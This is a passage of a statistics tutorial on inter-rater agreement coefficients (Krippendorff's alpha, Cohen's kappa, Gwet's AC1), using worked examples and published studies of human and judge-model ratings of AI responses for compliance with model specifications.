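| 3 | 6, 5 | 7, 7 |
| 4 | 5, 6 | 1, 5 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 5, 1 |
| 6 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Alpha, nominal** | **0.61** | **0.21** |
| **Alpha, ordinal** | **0.95** | **0.66** |
| **Alpha, interval** | **0.97** | **0.53** |
| **Alpha after the cut** | **0.39** | **1.00** |

Both sets contain the same 12 scores, paired differently, so under any one distance function they have the same expected disagreement. In the first set the raters disagree twice, never by more than one point, but both disagreements cross the cut, so alpha drops from 0.97 with interval distance to 0.39 on the compliance labels. In the second set they twice differ by four points, but their scores are always on the same side of the cut, so their compliance labels agree perfectly.

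In the first set, raw agreement stays at four of six responses after the cut, but alpha falls below even the nominal 0.61 because chance agreement is higher with fewer possible labels.

Krippendorff argues that reliability should ideally reflect the disagreements that matter in the later analysis. A study that publishes compliance rates should therefore report alpha for the labels after converting scores to compliant or noncompliant, since alpha for the scores could be high even when raters often disagree on the verdict. Alpha for the scores is more relevant when the result is an average. For example, *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) used five judge models to score from 1 to 5 how well a model predicted a person's behavior, and its main outcome was the mean score.

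Krippendorff suggests comparing the results of different functions to find out which kind of scale the raters had in mind. However, a team that tries several functions and reports the highest value will make its raters look more reliable than they are.

### Partial credit and weighted kappa

Researchers can also set the distances between labels themselves. According to Artstein and Poesio, alpha works with any distances as long as identical labels have a distance of zero. If "compliant" and "violation" are 1 apart, a team could place a third label, "ambiguous", at 0.5 from each. Numbering the three labels 0, 1 and 2, with "ambiguous" as 1, and using the interval function would be more lenient on disagreements involving "ambiguous", because squaring makes their distance a quarter of the full distance.

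Weighted kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1968, does the same for two raters but, like his original kappa, estimates expected disagreement from each rater's own label rates. Artstein and Poesio compare it with alpha on 100 utterances that two people sorted into three categories, one of them halfway between the other two. The raters disagreed on 12 utterances, and 6 of these disagreements involved the middle category. Alpha and weighted kappa were both 0.816, while the unweighted coefficients were about 0.80. Partial credit made little difference because it lowered both expected and observed disagreement.

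Cohen allowed the weights to be asymmetric. If the raters are a policy specialist and a judge model, a team could weight a disagreement more heavily when the judge passes a response the specialist flagged than when it flags one the specialist passed. Alpha can't make this distinction because it doesn't record which rater gave which label.

### Krippendorff's cut-offs

Krippendorff recommends rejecting data with alpha below 0.667 and, in most cases, treating data as reliable at 0.800 or above, according to the summary of his 2019 textbook in ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*. The limits should be stricter when the results could endanger a life. He first proposed the lower limit very tentatively in 1980, and by 2004 he was calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard", as Artstein and Poesio report.

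His general reason is that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely. Raters can beat chance and still be too unreliable, so Hayes and Krippendorff dismiss the usual test against chance as irrelevant and ask whether the departure from perfect agreement is tolerable. They estimate a 95% probability that the true ordinal alpha for their newspaper ratings is below 0.8, but only about a 1% probability that it is below 0.7. The ratings are therefore probably good enough for a study that requires an alpha of at least 0.7, but not for one that requires 0.8.

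Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 cut-off to Krippendorff's remark that correlations between coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was lower. He also assumed that the disagreements were random. To test the cut-off, they simulated labels with known errors and trained a classifier on them. Random errors had little effect on the classifier. When the simulated rater overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was misleadingly high, in one condition even with kappa above 0.8. A developer who trains a classifier on compliance labels could have the same problem if raters systematically misread a provision.

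Random errors also matter when measuring a low violation rate. Suppose that 5% of responses really are violations and each rater independently mislabels 1% of responses. Alpha would be about 0.82, above the cut-off, but the raters would report a violation rate of 5.9%, nearly a fifth too high. Wrongly flagged responses would outnumber missed violations because far more responses are compliant.

Both running examples, at 0.236 and 0.478, are well below 0.667. Agreement among the three judge models that labeled responses against the whole Model Spec is also well below 0.667, because with 15,000 labels their alpha would equal their Fleiss' kappa of 0.42.

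Skewed labels affect alpha too. If raters give only one violation label in a study, alpha is 0, whether they judged 10 responses or 10,000. For a provision that models rarely violate, a low alpha may therefore reflect the shortage of violations as well as the quality of the judgments. *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016) objects that alpha's chance agreement falls as the task gets harder, although one would expect raters to guess more on hard cases.

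## Why kappa is low when nearly every response complies

Raters A and B agreed on 90 of 100 responses, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.23. Kappa is this low because they flagged so few responses. Suppose two more raters, D and E, also agree on 90 of 100 responses, but under a provision that the model violates about half the time:

| | A and B | D and E |
|---|---|---|
| Both say compliant | 88 | 45 |
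| Both say violation | 2 | 45 |
| Only the first rater flags | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater flags | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.870 | 0.500 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.23** | **0.80** |

Both pairs disagree 10 times, but D and E's kappa is more than three times A and B's. A and B's agreement is "fair" and D and E's is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's 1977 verbal scale, which is reproduced in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*. The prevalence effect is this fall in kappa as one label becomes dominant while raw agreement stays the same.

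### Why each disagreement costs more

If two raters each flag a share $v$ of the responses, they would disagree on $2v(1-v)$ of them by chance, so kappa is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1 - p_o}{2v(1-v)}$$

Kappa's denominator shrinks as violations become rarer. One disagreement per 100 responses lowers kappa by 0.02 when half the labels are violations, by 0.08 when 7% are, and by about 0.5 when 1% are. Ten disagreements therefore lower kappa by 0.20 for D and E, but by 0.77 for A and B.

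The next table keeps raw agreement at 0.90 and changes only the violation rate:

| Violation rate | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa | Violation-specific agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 7% | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

As violations become rarer, kappa declines slowly until they make up about a fifth of the labels, and then it drops steeply. The table stops at 5% because two raters who disagree on 10 of 100 responses must have at least 10 violation labels between them, which is 5% of their 200 labels. At that point, they disagree about every response that either of them labeled a violation.

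The steep slope also means that a single label can change kappa a lot. If one changed label had turned a disputed response into one that both judges flagged, A and B's kappa would have risen from 0.23 to 0.35, but D and E's only from 0.80 to 0.82. This is why *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens) warns that kappa typically has a large standard error when one label is much more common than the other.

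### When one rater is stricter

Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to the prevalence effect in 1990 as one of two paradoxes of kappa. The other is the bias effect, which raises kappa from 0.23 to 0.26 when A flags all 10 disputed responses.

In 1993, Byrt, Bishop and Carlin defined an index for each effect. For compliance labels, they are:

$$PI = \frac{\text{both compliant} - \text{both violation}}{\text{all responses}} \qquad BI = \frac{\text{only A flags} - \text{only B flags}}{\text{all responses}}$$

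The prevalence index, $PI$, is 0 when the two labels are equally common and close to 1 when nearly every response complies. The bias index, $BI$, is the difference between the raters' violation rates. Together with raw agreement, they determine kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{2(1 - p_o)}{1 - PI^2 + BI^2}$$

| | Prevalence index | Bias index | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.86 | 0 | 0.232 |
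| A flags all 10 disputed responses | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.260 |
| D and E | 0 | 0 | 0.800 |
| D flags all 10 disputed responses | 0 | 0.10 | 0.802 |

Because the formula squares both indices, a prevalence index of 0.86 subtracts 0.74 from the denominator, while a bias index of 0.10 adds only 0.01. Bias has a large effect only when raters disagree often. Suppose two raters agree on 30 compliant responses and 30 violations and disagree on the other 40. Kappa is 0.20 if each rater marks half of the disputed responses as violations, and 0.31 if one rater marks them all as violations.

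Byrt and colleagues also proposed an adjusted kappa that sets both indices to zero. It simplifies to $2p_o - 1$, which is 0.80 for every row of the table. It would also be 0.80 for two raters who each flagged 5 of 100 responses but never the same one. The adjustment only rescales raw agreement, so it can't show whether the raters recognize the same violations.

The bias index is more useful for diagnosing disagreement. If A flagged all 10 disputed responses, A also flagged both of the responses that B flagged. A and B may then have similar views about which responses are worst and differ only on where to draw the line, which a clearer threshold in the provision might fix. If each flagged half of the disputed responses, there is no sign that such a simple fix would work.

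### The dispute over low values

Statisticians have argued for more than 30 years about whether the prevalence effect is a flaw. Critics object that kappa gives good raters low scores because of the material they happen to receive. Suppose two raters each label 95% of violations and 95% of compliant responses correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of responses whatever the true violation rate is, but their kappa is 0.81 if half of the responses are violations and 0.25 if 2% are. A low kappa alone therefore doesn't show that raters are careless.

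Zhao, Liu and Deng listed 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities of agreement coefficients in *Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices*. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), a growing number of researchers have complained since 2013 about the results kappa and alpha produce. Some want to replace kappa altogether. Gwet (2008) offered AC1 as a more stable alternative in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, and Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) suggest in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* that it might always be appropriate to use AC1.

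The most striking example in Zec and colleagues is weaker than it first appears. Three evaluators recorded whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomized individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 0.842 and kappa was 0.042, which the paper presents as an example of the paradox. But one evaluator never chose "community", and the other two chose it four and six times. The 0.842 matches the share of trials with unanimous labels, 48 of 57. If that is what it measures, at least one evaluator chose "community" for nine trials, and two evaluators chose it for only one of those nine. The kappa of 0.042 matches the average of the three pairwise kappas, two of which are zero because one evaluator gave every trial the same label. The low kappa reflects how little the evaluators agreed on which trials had randomized communities.

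The same evaluators also classified each trial's design, with agreement of 0.719 and a kappa of 0.230. Zec and colleagues say the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs, which is a real weakness in the ratings that a good coefficient should reflect.

Zec and colleagues also say the problem starts at a prevalence of about 60%, which seems too cautious. Two raters with 90% raw agreement have a kappa of 0.79 when 60% of their labels are in one category, barely below the 0.80 they would have with an even split.

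Defenders of kappa and alpha, including Krippendorff, reply that labels with little variation contain little information about reliability. Raters who seldom see a violation have few chances to show that they can recognize one. Werner Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence does not matter. The raters with 95% accuracy illustrate why someone might accept a lower kappa when violations are rare. They are equally accurate in both cases, but 95% of each rater's flags are correct when half of the responses are violations, and only 28% are correct when 2% are violations.

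Part of the argument is about what "reliability" means. Krippendorff objected to defining it as the degree of agreement in judges' ratings. *Do Not Force Agreement* answers that many scholars define it this way and that Krippendorff once treated reliability and agreement as synonyms.

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes agreement, which is an absolute measure, from reliability, which is a relative one. A scale with an error of half a kilogram works well for adults, whose weights differ by tens of kilograms, but not for newborn babies, because the same error is much larger relative to the differences between their weights. Kappa is a relative measure because it compares disagreement with the variation in the labels. A clinician who asks whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis wants an absolute measure, so de Vet and colleagues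 recommend calculating agreement separately for each label.

### Testing both positions on the running table

Violation-specific agreement has a counterpart for the compliant label. For A and B, the two figures are:

$$\text{compliant: } \frac{2 \times 88}{2 \times 88 + 10} = 0.95 \qquad \text{violation: } \frac{2 \times 2}{2 \times 2 + 10} = 0.29$$

For D and E, both figures are 0.90. A and B also disagree on 10 responses, which is few compared with the 88 they both labeled compliant but many compared with the 2 they both flagged.

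Agreement on compliant responses provides almost no evidence of careful reading. A and B have an agreement of 0.95, but random labels at the same rates would give 0.93, and rater C, who passed every response unread, reaches 0.96 with A. The 0.95 therefore does not show that A and B are good raters whom kappa treats unfairly.

Violation-specific agreement is more informative, since random flags would give a value of only 0.07. Kappa is close to violation-specific agreement when violations are rare, because random flags would seldom match. A and B's low kappa is therefore a fair description of how little their flags agree.

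Whether A and B are good at detecting violations is a separate question, and their table can't answer it. Suppose that each response has one correct label, that both raters are equally accurate and better than chance, and that their mistakes are independent. Two very different explanations would then fit the table exactly:

| | True violation rate | Violations each rater catches | Compliant responses each rater wrongly flags |
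|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive raters, few violations | 1.7% | 100% | 5.4% |
| Insensitive raters, many violations | 24.5% | 29% | 0% |

Many combinations between these extremes would also fit. Under the same assumptions, D and E must each catch at least 90% of violations and wrongly flag at most 10% of compliant responses. Krippendorff is therefore right that the running table contains little information about the raters' ability. Labeling more responses wouldn't help if the proportions stayed the same, because both explanations would still fit. A third rater or a set of responses with known violations could help distinguish between the two explanations.

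Kappa is not a fixed property of the raters, as its critics point out, but its defenders are right that this doesn't make a low value wrong. Concluding from 0.23 that A and B are careless would be a mistake, though a less serious one than concluding from 0.90 that their flags are dependable.

### SpecEval and its human study

SpecEval, the audit by Ahmed and colleagues, shows that a low kappa is hard to interpret when a study doesn't publish the full table. The audit covered 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution and 23 from the rules for Google's Sparrow. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,360 prompts from these statements, and the auditors gave them to 16 models from six developers. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the responses, using the text of each statement and examples of good and bad behavior.

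To compare these judges with people, Ahmed and colleagues took a sample of OpenAI statements and chose one prompt for each. They collected responses from the same three models, which gave 60 responses in all. Three annotators from the crowdworking platform Prolific, paid about $14 an hour, labeled each response as compliant or not. The study reports Cohen's kappa for every pair of people and for each person with each judge:

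| | Person 2 | Person 3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person 1** | 0.226 | −0.023 | 0.152 | 0.338 | 0.257 |
| **Person 2** | | 0.014 | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.211 |
| **Person 3** | | | −0.010 | 0.104 | −0.090 |

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low kappa values to prevalence, since most responses were compliant. That explanation requires a more extreme imbalance than the main audit found, where OpenAI's own model complied with its specification in about 76% of cases. If two people each labeled 80% of responses compliant and agreed on 90% of them, their kappa would be 0.69. At the same 80% rate, the human pair with a kappa of 0.226 would have agreed on only 75% of responses, and the other two human pairs on 67% and 68%.

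Persons 1 and 2 could have agreed on 90% of the responses only if each labeled about 93% of them compliant. This is possible, because crowdworkers may be more lenient than judge models. Each person would then have flagged about four of the 60 responses, and their kappa would depend on one or two shared flags. The appendix gives neither the raw agreement nor the people's label rates, so readers can't tell whether the annotators rarely saw violations or often disagreed about them. It does report that Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient judge model and GPT-4.1 the strictest.

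Even if violations were very rare, a kappa near zero would still mean that two annotators' flags overlapped hardly more than random flags would. The annotators might not be to blame for a low kappa when violations are rare, but that wouldn't make their labels a better standard for checking the judges.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore focus on relative values, and find that each person's average kappa with the judges is at least as high as their average with the other people. Person 1 averages 0.249 with the judges and 0.102 with the other people, and person 2 averages 0.173 and 0.120. But person 3, who agreed with almost nobody beyond chance, lowers the other two people's averages with humans. The kappa between persons 1 and 2 is 0.226, which is slightly below person 1's average with the judges and above person 2's.

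These differences are also small compared with the sampling error. With 60 responses, the standard error of a kappa near zero is about 0.13, so even the kappa of 0.226 between persons 1 and 2 is less than two standard errors from zero. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because the 60 responses answer only about 20 prompts. The study is too small to show that judge models agree with people as well as people agree with each other. It also has only about one prompt per statement, which is too few to show which provisions people found unclear.

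### Two cases that can be checked

Other studies publish enough detail to show why kappa is low. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked three law students to judge GPT-5.4's analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. One question was whether each analysis included each of four required steps of legal reasoning. The students were unanimous on all but 11 of 240 steps. Pairwise agreement was 97%, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.14.

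Raina and colleagues attribute the low kappa to a known artifact that arises when nearly every step is present. Their published averages imply that the students gave 13 "missing" labels out of 720. To fit the other figures, nine of the disputed steps must have had one "missing" label each and two must have had two each, so no step had three. When one student marked a step as missing, the chance that a randomly chosen second student agreed was only 0.15.

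This only slightly weakens the finding that GPT-5.4 usually includes the required steps. It matters more for claims about which steps are absent, because those rest on a few labels that other students mostly rejected. The main one is that the model sometimes skips the lawfulness test when the prompt doesn't describe the steps. The results from the study's judge models show the same gap, which gives this claim some support beyond the human labels.

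In *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), five judge models sorted malicious prompts into requests for working code and requests for information. On the 160 prompts from the RedCode collection, raw agreement was 0.85 and Fleiss' kappa was −0.081. Young and Moody consider kappa uninformative here and recommend raw agreement instead. But kappa is negative because no two judges ever chose "information" for the same prompt. All five chose "code" for 100 prompts, and on each of the other 60, four chose "code" and one chose "information". If the same judge cast most of the 60 "information" votes, that judge probably understood the categories differently. Counting the votes per judge would show whether this happened.

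The table below puts these cases beside the invented ones. For the clinical trials, it uses the pairwise agreement that the published counts imply.

| Labels | Raw agreement | Share of the rarer label | Kappa | Agreement on the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues, missing steps | 0.97 | 1.8% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Invented panel of three | 0.92 | 8.3% | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Raters A and B | 0.90 | 7.0% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
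| Zec and colleagues, community trials | 0.89 | 5.8% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Young and Moody, RedCode | 0.85 | 7.5% | −0.08 | 0.00 |

The law students have the highest raw agreement, but the invented panel is more than three times as likely to agree on the rarer label. In every row, kappa is close in value to agreement on the rarer label.

### A routine for diagnosing a low kappa

A researcher who finds high raw agreement and low kappa can usually locate the cause with four checks.

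1. Write out the full table. Two raters need only four counts, and a panel needs the number of responses with zero, one, two or more violation votes. Check whether any rater used only one label, because every defined pairwise kappa with that rater will be zero.

2. Compare the raters' violation rates and see who flagged the disputed responses. If A and B were equally strict, all 10 disagreements would fall on one side only about once in 500 studies. Such a pattern suggests different thresholds, while an even split suggests that the raters notice different problems or interpret the provision differently.

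3. Compare violation-specific agreement with the violation rate. If the two are close, the raters are not identifying the same responses, and high raw agreement is no reason to trust their flags. If violation-specific agreement is clearly higher, as with 0.29 against 0.07, the raters share some judgment. Whether it is enough depends on the use. A team might accept 0.29 if each flag only sends a response for further review, but it would need much more to publish individual flags as confirmed violations.

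4. Count the responses that at least one rater flagged, and read them. A and B's result depends on 12 responses, which one person can review in an afternoon. If there are too few to support a conclusion, the raters can also label a set with more violations. The judges in Young and Moody had a kappa of 0.91 on another collection where both labels were common, so they could apply the distinction well to some material. The study should report such a set separately, because Erdmann and colleagues warn that nonrandom sampling can substantially bias estimates of agreement.

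## Gwet's AC1 and what it counts as chance

Raters A and B have a Cohen's kappa of 0.23 and an AC1 of 0.885. Both coefficients use the same raw agreement of 0.90 and differ only in the estimated chance agreement, which is 0.870 for kappa and 0.130 for AC1. Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for cases like this, in which raters agree often and one label is rare.

### Certain labels and coin flips

Gwet objects that kappa treats every label as a potential guess. His handbook chapter, *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, draws on research on psychiatric diagnosis, which distinguishes textbook cases, which clinicians classify with little or no error, from the rest, on which they may guess. He therefore counts an agreement as chance only if at least one rater was in doubt. Compliance labels are probably similar. A rater who checks a plain pasta recipe for flattery has no need to guess, so it seems odd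 to discount that label as if it might have been random.

In 2008, Gwet built a model on this idea. For each response, a rater is either certain and gives the correct label, or is uncertain and flips a fair coin. If at least one rater flips a coin, the two labels match half the time. Chance agreement is therefore half the share of responses on which at least one rater flips a coin.

Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet approximates it from the label rates. Coin flips would produce equal numbers of both labels, so he takes an even split as a sign of guessing and a lopsided split as a sign of certainty. His measure is the variance of the labels, $v(1-v)$, divided by its largest possible value, 1/4, where $v$ is the pooled violation rate. That gives $4v(1-v)$ for the share of responses with a coin flip, and half of it for chance agreement:

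$$p_e = 2v(1-v) = 2 \times 0.07 \times 0.93 = 0.130 \qquad AC_1 = \frac{0.90 - 0.130}{1 - 0.130} = 0.885$$

The approximation assumes that A or B guessed on about 26 of the 100 responses and that their labels matched by luck on 13 of those. AC1 removes these 13 and is the share of the remaining 87 responses on which A and B agreed, or 77/87.

The chance term is highest, at 0.5, when half the labels are violations, and it is 0 when every label is the same. Two raters who pass every response therefore have an AC1 of 1, but their kappa is undefined. Gwet reasons that in this case "the raters must know what they are doing". They might, but two people who passed everything without reading it, as rater C did, would also get an AC1 of 1.

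AC1's assumption that an unsure rater is equally likely to choose either label is also open to question. Some researchers have suggested that unsure raters lean toward the more common label. Gwet replies that a rater who thinks one label is more likely should choose it, and that the choice is then no longer random. But raters can also lean toward a label out of habit or because of their instructions. If the instructions require raters to pass any response they are unsure about, they will label those responses "compliant", and AC1 will treat those labels as evidence of certainty.

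The model also allows a more direct calculation. Raters disagree only when at least one of them flips a coin, and a coin flip is as likely to produce a match as a mismatch, so there should be as many chance agreements as disagreements. A and B disagreed on 10 responses, so about 10 of their 90 agreements would be due to chance. Removing those leaves 80 agreements among 90 responses, or 0.889, which is very close to AC1.

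D and E flagged half of their responses and also disagreed on 10, so the model again gives 0.889. Their AC1 is 0.80, because with an even split the approximation sets the probability that at least one rater guessed on a response at 1. AC1 is most accurate under its own model when one label is rare, which is the case Gwet had in mind.

### More raters, more labels and a fixed baseline

For a panel, AC1 uses the same raw agreement as Fleiss' kappa. With $q$ possible labels, and $\pi_k$ as the share of all labels that fall in category $k$, chance agreement is

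$$p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

For the invented panel of three, with a violation rate of 8.3%, AC1's chance agreement is 0.153. The panel's AC1 is 0.91, and its Fleiss' kappa is 0.48.

AC2 extends AC1 to graded labels by giving partial credit for near misses, and its value depends on the weights used. For GPT-4o as a judge of legal search results on a scale from 1 to 4, *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) reports an AC2 of 0.63 with linear weights and 0.78 with quadratic ones.

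The simpler Brennan-Prediger coefficient sets chance agreement at $1/q$, as if raters chose among the labels with equal probability. With two labels, the coefficient is $2p_o - 1$, which is also the prevalence-adjusted kappa of Byrt and colleagues, and it equals 0.80 for A and B. Xie (2013), in *Agree or Disagree?*, traces the formula to Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein in 1954 and cites Krippendorff's finding that researchers have since proposed at least five equivalent measures as improvements on kappa. AC1's chance term can't exceed $1/q$, so AC1 is never lower than the Brennan-Prediger coefficient for the same labels.

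Both coefficients depend on how many labels the form offers, including labels nobody uses. If the form had also offered "ambiguous" and neither A nor B had chosen it, AC1 would be 0.893 instead of 0.885, and the Brennan-Prediger coefficient would be 0.85 instead of 0.80, but kappa would still be 0.23.

A similar problem can be much larger when raters check each response against many provisions and the study pools the results. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, give an example with three annotators who marked 31 types of bias in four news sentences. Nobody ever marked 20 of the 31 types. The table shows the pooled coefficients with and without those 20:

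| Types included | Fleiss-type kappa | Brennan-Prediger | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| The 11 that somebody marked | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Four sentences are far too few to judge the annotators, as Menzner and Leidner stress, but the arithmetic would be the same in a large study. A team could raise its pooled AC1 by adding provisions that no response could plausibly violate. Reporting each provision separately avoids this.

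### How AC1 responds to rare violations

AC1 has become popular. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, count 3 citations of Gwet's 2008 paper in 2010 and 160 in 2021. They report that researchers have faced criticism for still using kappa, and they think this criticism is mistaken.

Their main objection concerns AC1's chance term. If two raters each flag a share $v$ of the responses independently, their expected disagreement is $2v(1-v)$, and AC1 uses this quantity as chance agreement. Kappa instead uses the agreement expected from independent raters. For equally strict raters such as A and B, the two chance terms add up to 1.

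Because one figure rises as the other falls, AC1 and kappa respond to rare violations in opposite ways. The next table adds the other two coefficients to the kappa values given earlier for equally strict raters with a raw agreement of 0.90:

| Violation rate | Cohen's kappa | Brennan-Prediger | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
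| 10% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 7% | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.885 |
| 5% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

AC1 is highest in the last row, where the raters never flag the same response. Xie considers AC1's mild dependence on prevalence desirable, because readers would expect high reliability when two qualified raters often agree. Here Xie assumes the raters are qualified, but an agreement study is often meant to help establish that.

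Chance agreement equals expected disagreement in AC1 because of the model Gwet derived it from. If no response is really a violation and both raters are equally prone to guessing, every flag comes from a coin flip. The raters' flags are then independent, and the raters disagree on $2v(1-v)$ of the responses. Since the model has as many chance agreements as disagreements, $2v(1-v)$ is also the correct figure for chance agreement. Vach and Gerke find the comparison counterintuitive, but it follows from the model. However, for equally uncertain raters, the figure is exactly right only if every response in the study has the same correct label, which is an awkward assumption when the study is meant to test whether raters can recognize violations.

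Vach and Gerke also show that AC1 can be high when raters share no judgment at all. The clearest test is the earlier pair of independent raters who each say "compliant" 93% of the time. Their raw agreement of 0.8698 is exactly what kappa expects by chance, so their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is high:

$$AC_1 = \frac{0.8698 - 0.1302}{1 - 0.1302} = 0.85$$

AC1 stays high even at the lowest agreement that the label rates allow. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each give a positive rating to 90% of cases, and none of the negative ratings coincide:

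| | Second rater: positive | Second rater: negative |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater: positive** | 80 | 10 |
| **First rater: negative** | 10 | 0 |

Raw agreement is 0.80, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

The same calculations for the running examples show how little AC1 separates very different pairs of raters:

| Pair | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C, who passed everything unread | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
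| A and B | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.885 |
| Independent raters who each flag 7% | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Raters who each flag 7% and never the same response | 0.86 | −0.08 | 0.84 |

A has a higher AC1 with C, who read nothing, than with B. If two raters each flag 7% of responses, their AC1 must be between 0.84 and 1, and random flagging gives 0.85. A and B's AC1 of 0.885 is 23% of the way from 0.85 to 1, which matches their kappa of 0.23. For equally strict raters, the two coefficients therefore contain the same information if the reader knows the violation rate, but a reader who doesn't know it could easily misread 0.885.

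This is why Vach and Gerke warn against applying Landis and Koch's verbal scale to AC1. On that scale, anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect", which would include every pair in the table. They leave open whether AC1 could be useful with a scale of its own.

### The clinical comparison

The best-known empirical case for AC1 comes from psychiatry. For *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, had pairs of clinicians interview 67 patients in Thailand and decide which of 12 personality disorders each patient had, if any. The analysis covers the four pairs with the most patients (8 to 19 each), giving 48 two-by-two tables. Across these tables, AC1 ranged from 0.752 to 1 and kappa from 0 to 1.

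Wongpakaran and colleagues call AC1 superior because it changed little with prevalence and stayed close to raw agreement. They had no independent diagnosis, so they could not test which coefficient was more accurate. Researchers correct for chance because raw agreement can mislead, so staying close to it is weak evidence for AC1.

Kappa was 0 in four of the individual tables, and in all four, one clinician diagnosed a single patient and the other diagnosed nobody. For example, one pair agreed that 9 of 10 patients did not have paranoid personality disorder and disagreed about the tenth. AC1 was 0.89, which reflects how often the two clinicians gave the same answer, even though they disagreed on the only diagnosis either of them made.

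A kappa of 0 isn't very informative here either. If the second clinician had made the same diagnosis, kappa would have been 1, so the result depends entirely on one patient. The advocates of AC1 are right that kappa is erratic in such small samples. But even with a steadier coefficient, ten patients with one disputed diagnosis aren't enough to tell whether clinicians recognize the disorder.

In another 10 of the 48 tables, neither clinician diagnosed anybody. Wongpakaran and colleagues list kappa as 1 for these tables, although kappa is undefined there. AC1 is 1, but the tables contain no evidence that the clinicians would have recognized a case.

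### Simulations and their definitions of true agreement

In a simulation, the researcher creates the raters and knows how they behave, but still has to decide which property of the raters a good coefficient should measure. That choice can determine which coefficient performs best.

Gwet's 2008 simulation used the coin-flip model. In each of 500 simulated studies, two raters classified between 20 and 100 cases, 95% of which truly belonged to one category. When both raters guessed on 5% of cases, AC1 was within 1% of the true reliability on average, while Cohen's kappa was 32% to 39% too low. When one rater guessed on 20% of cases and the other on 5%, AC1 was at most about 2% too low, and kappa was at least 56% too low.

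The "true reliability" was the share of agreements left after removing those that involved a coin flip. Vach and Gerke object that Gwet took this target from the framework he had used to derive AC1, so AC1 was bound to come closer to it. The algebra supports them. In the coin-flip model, chance agreement equals the disagreement rate, so the true value is

$$\frac{p_o - (1 - p_o)}{1 - (1 - p_o)} = \frac{2p_o - 1}{p_o}$$

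True reliability in the simulation depends only on raw agreement, so two pairs of raters who agree equally often have the same true reliability, whether or not they ever agree on a rare label. The simulation therefore could not show any advantage in a coefficient that measures agreement on the rare label.

When both simulated raters guessed on 5% of cases, about a third of their labels in the rarer category were wrong. Kappa for such raters would be about 0.64 in a very large sample. That is far below Gwet's true value of 0.95, but it seems reasonable when labels in the rarer category are wrong this often.

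Gwet also found that AC1 varied much less from sample to sample. With 100 cases, the standard deviation was about 0.16 for kappa and 0.03 for AC1. Konstantinidis, Le and Gao reached a similar result for panels of raters in *An Empirical Comparative Assessment of Inter-Rater Agreement of Binary Outcomes* (2022). According to Menzner and Leidner, that paper found that AC1 often had a lower variance than several versions of kappa, and recommended it for small samples with skewed labels.

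Much of this stability comes from AC1's narrower range. At a violation rate of 7%, one more disagreement per 100 responses lowers kappa by 0.08 but AC1 by 0.01. The difference between perfect agreement and random flagging shrinks in the same proportion, from 1 on kappa to 0.15 on AC1. A smaller standard deviation therefore doesn't help distinguish good raters from random ones. It would be an advantage only if AC1's absolute value were what mattered.

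*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* avoids assumptions about raters by calculating coefficients for every possible two-by-two table with up to 68 observations, more than a million in all. It compares them with Holley and Guilford's G, which is raw agreement rescaled as $2p_o - 1$. AC1 performs best among the alternatives to G, and the paper concludes that kappa measures association instead of agreement. Because G is the benchmark, the comparison shows which coefficients behave most like rescaled raw agreement but gives no independent reason to prefer them.

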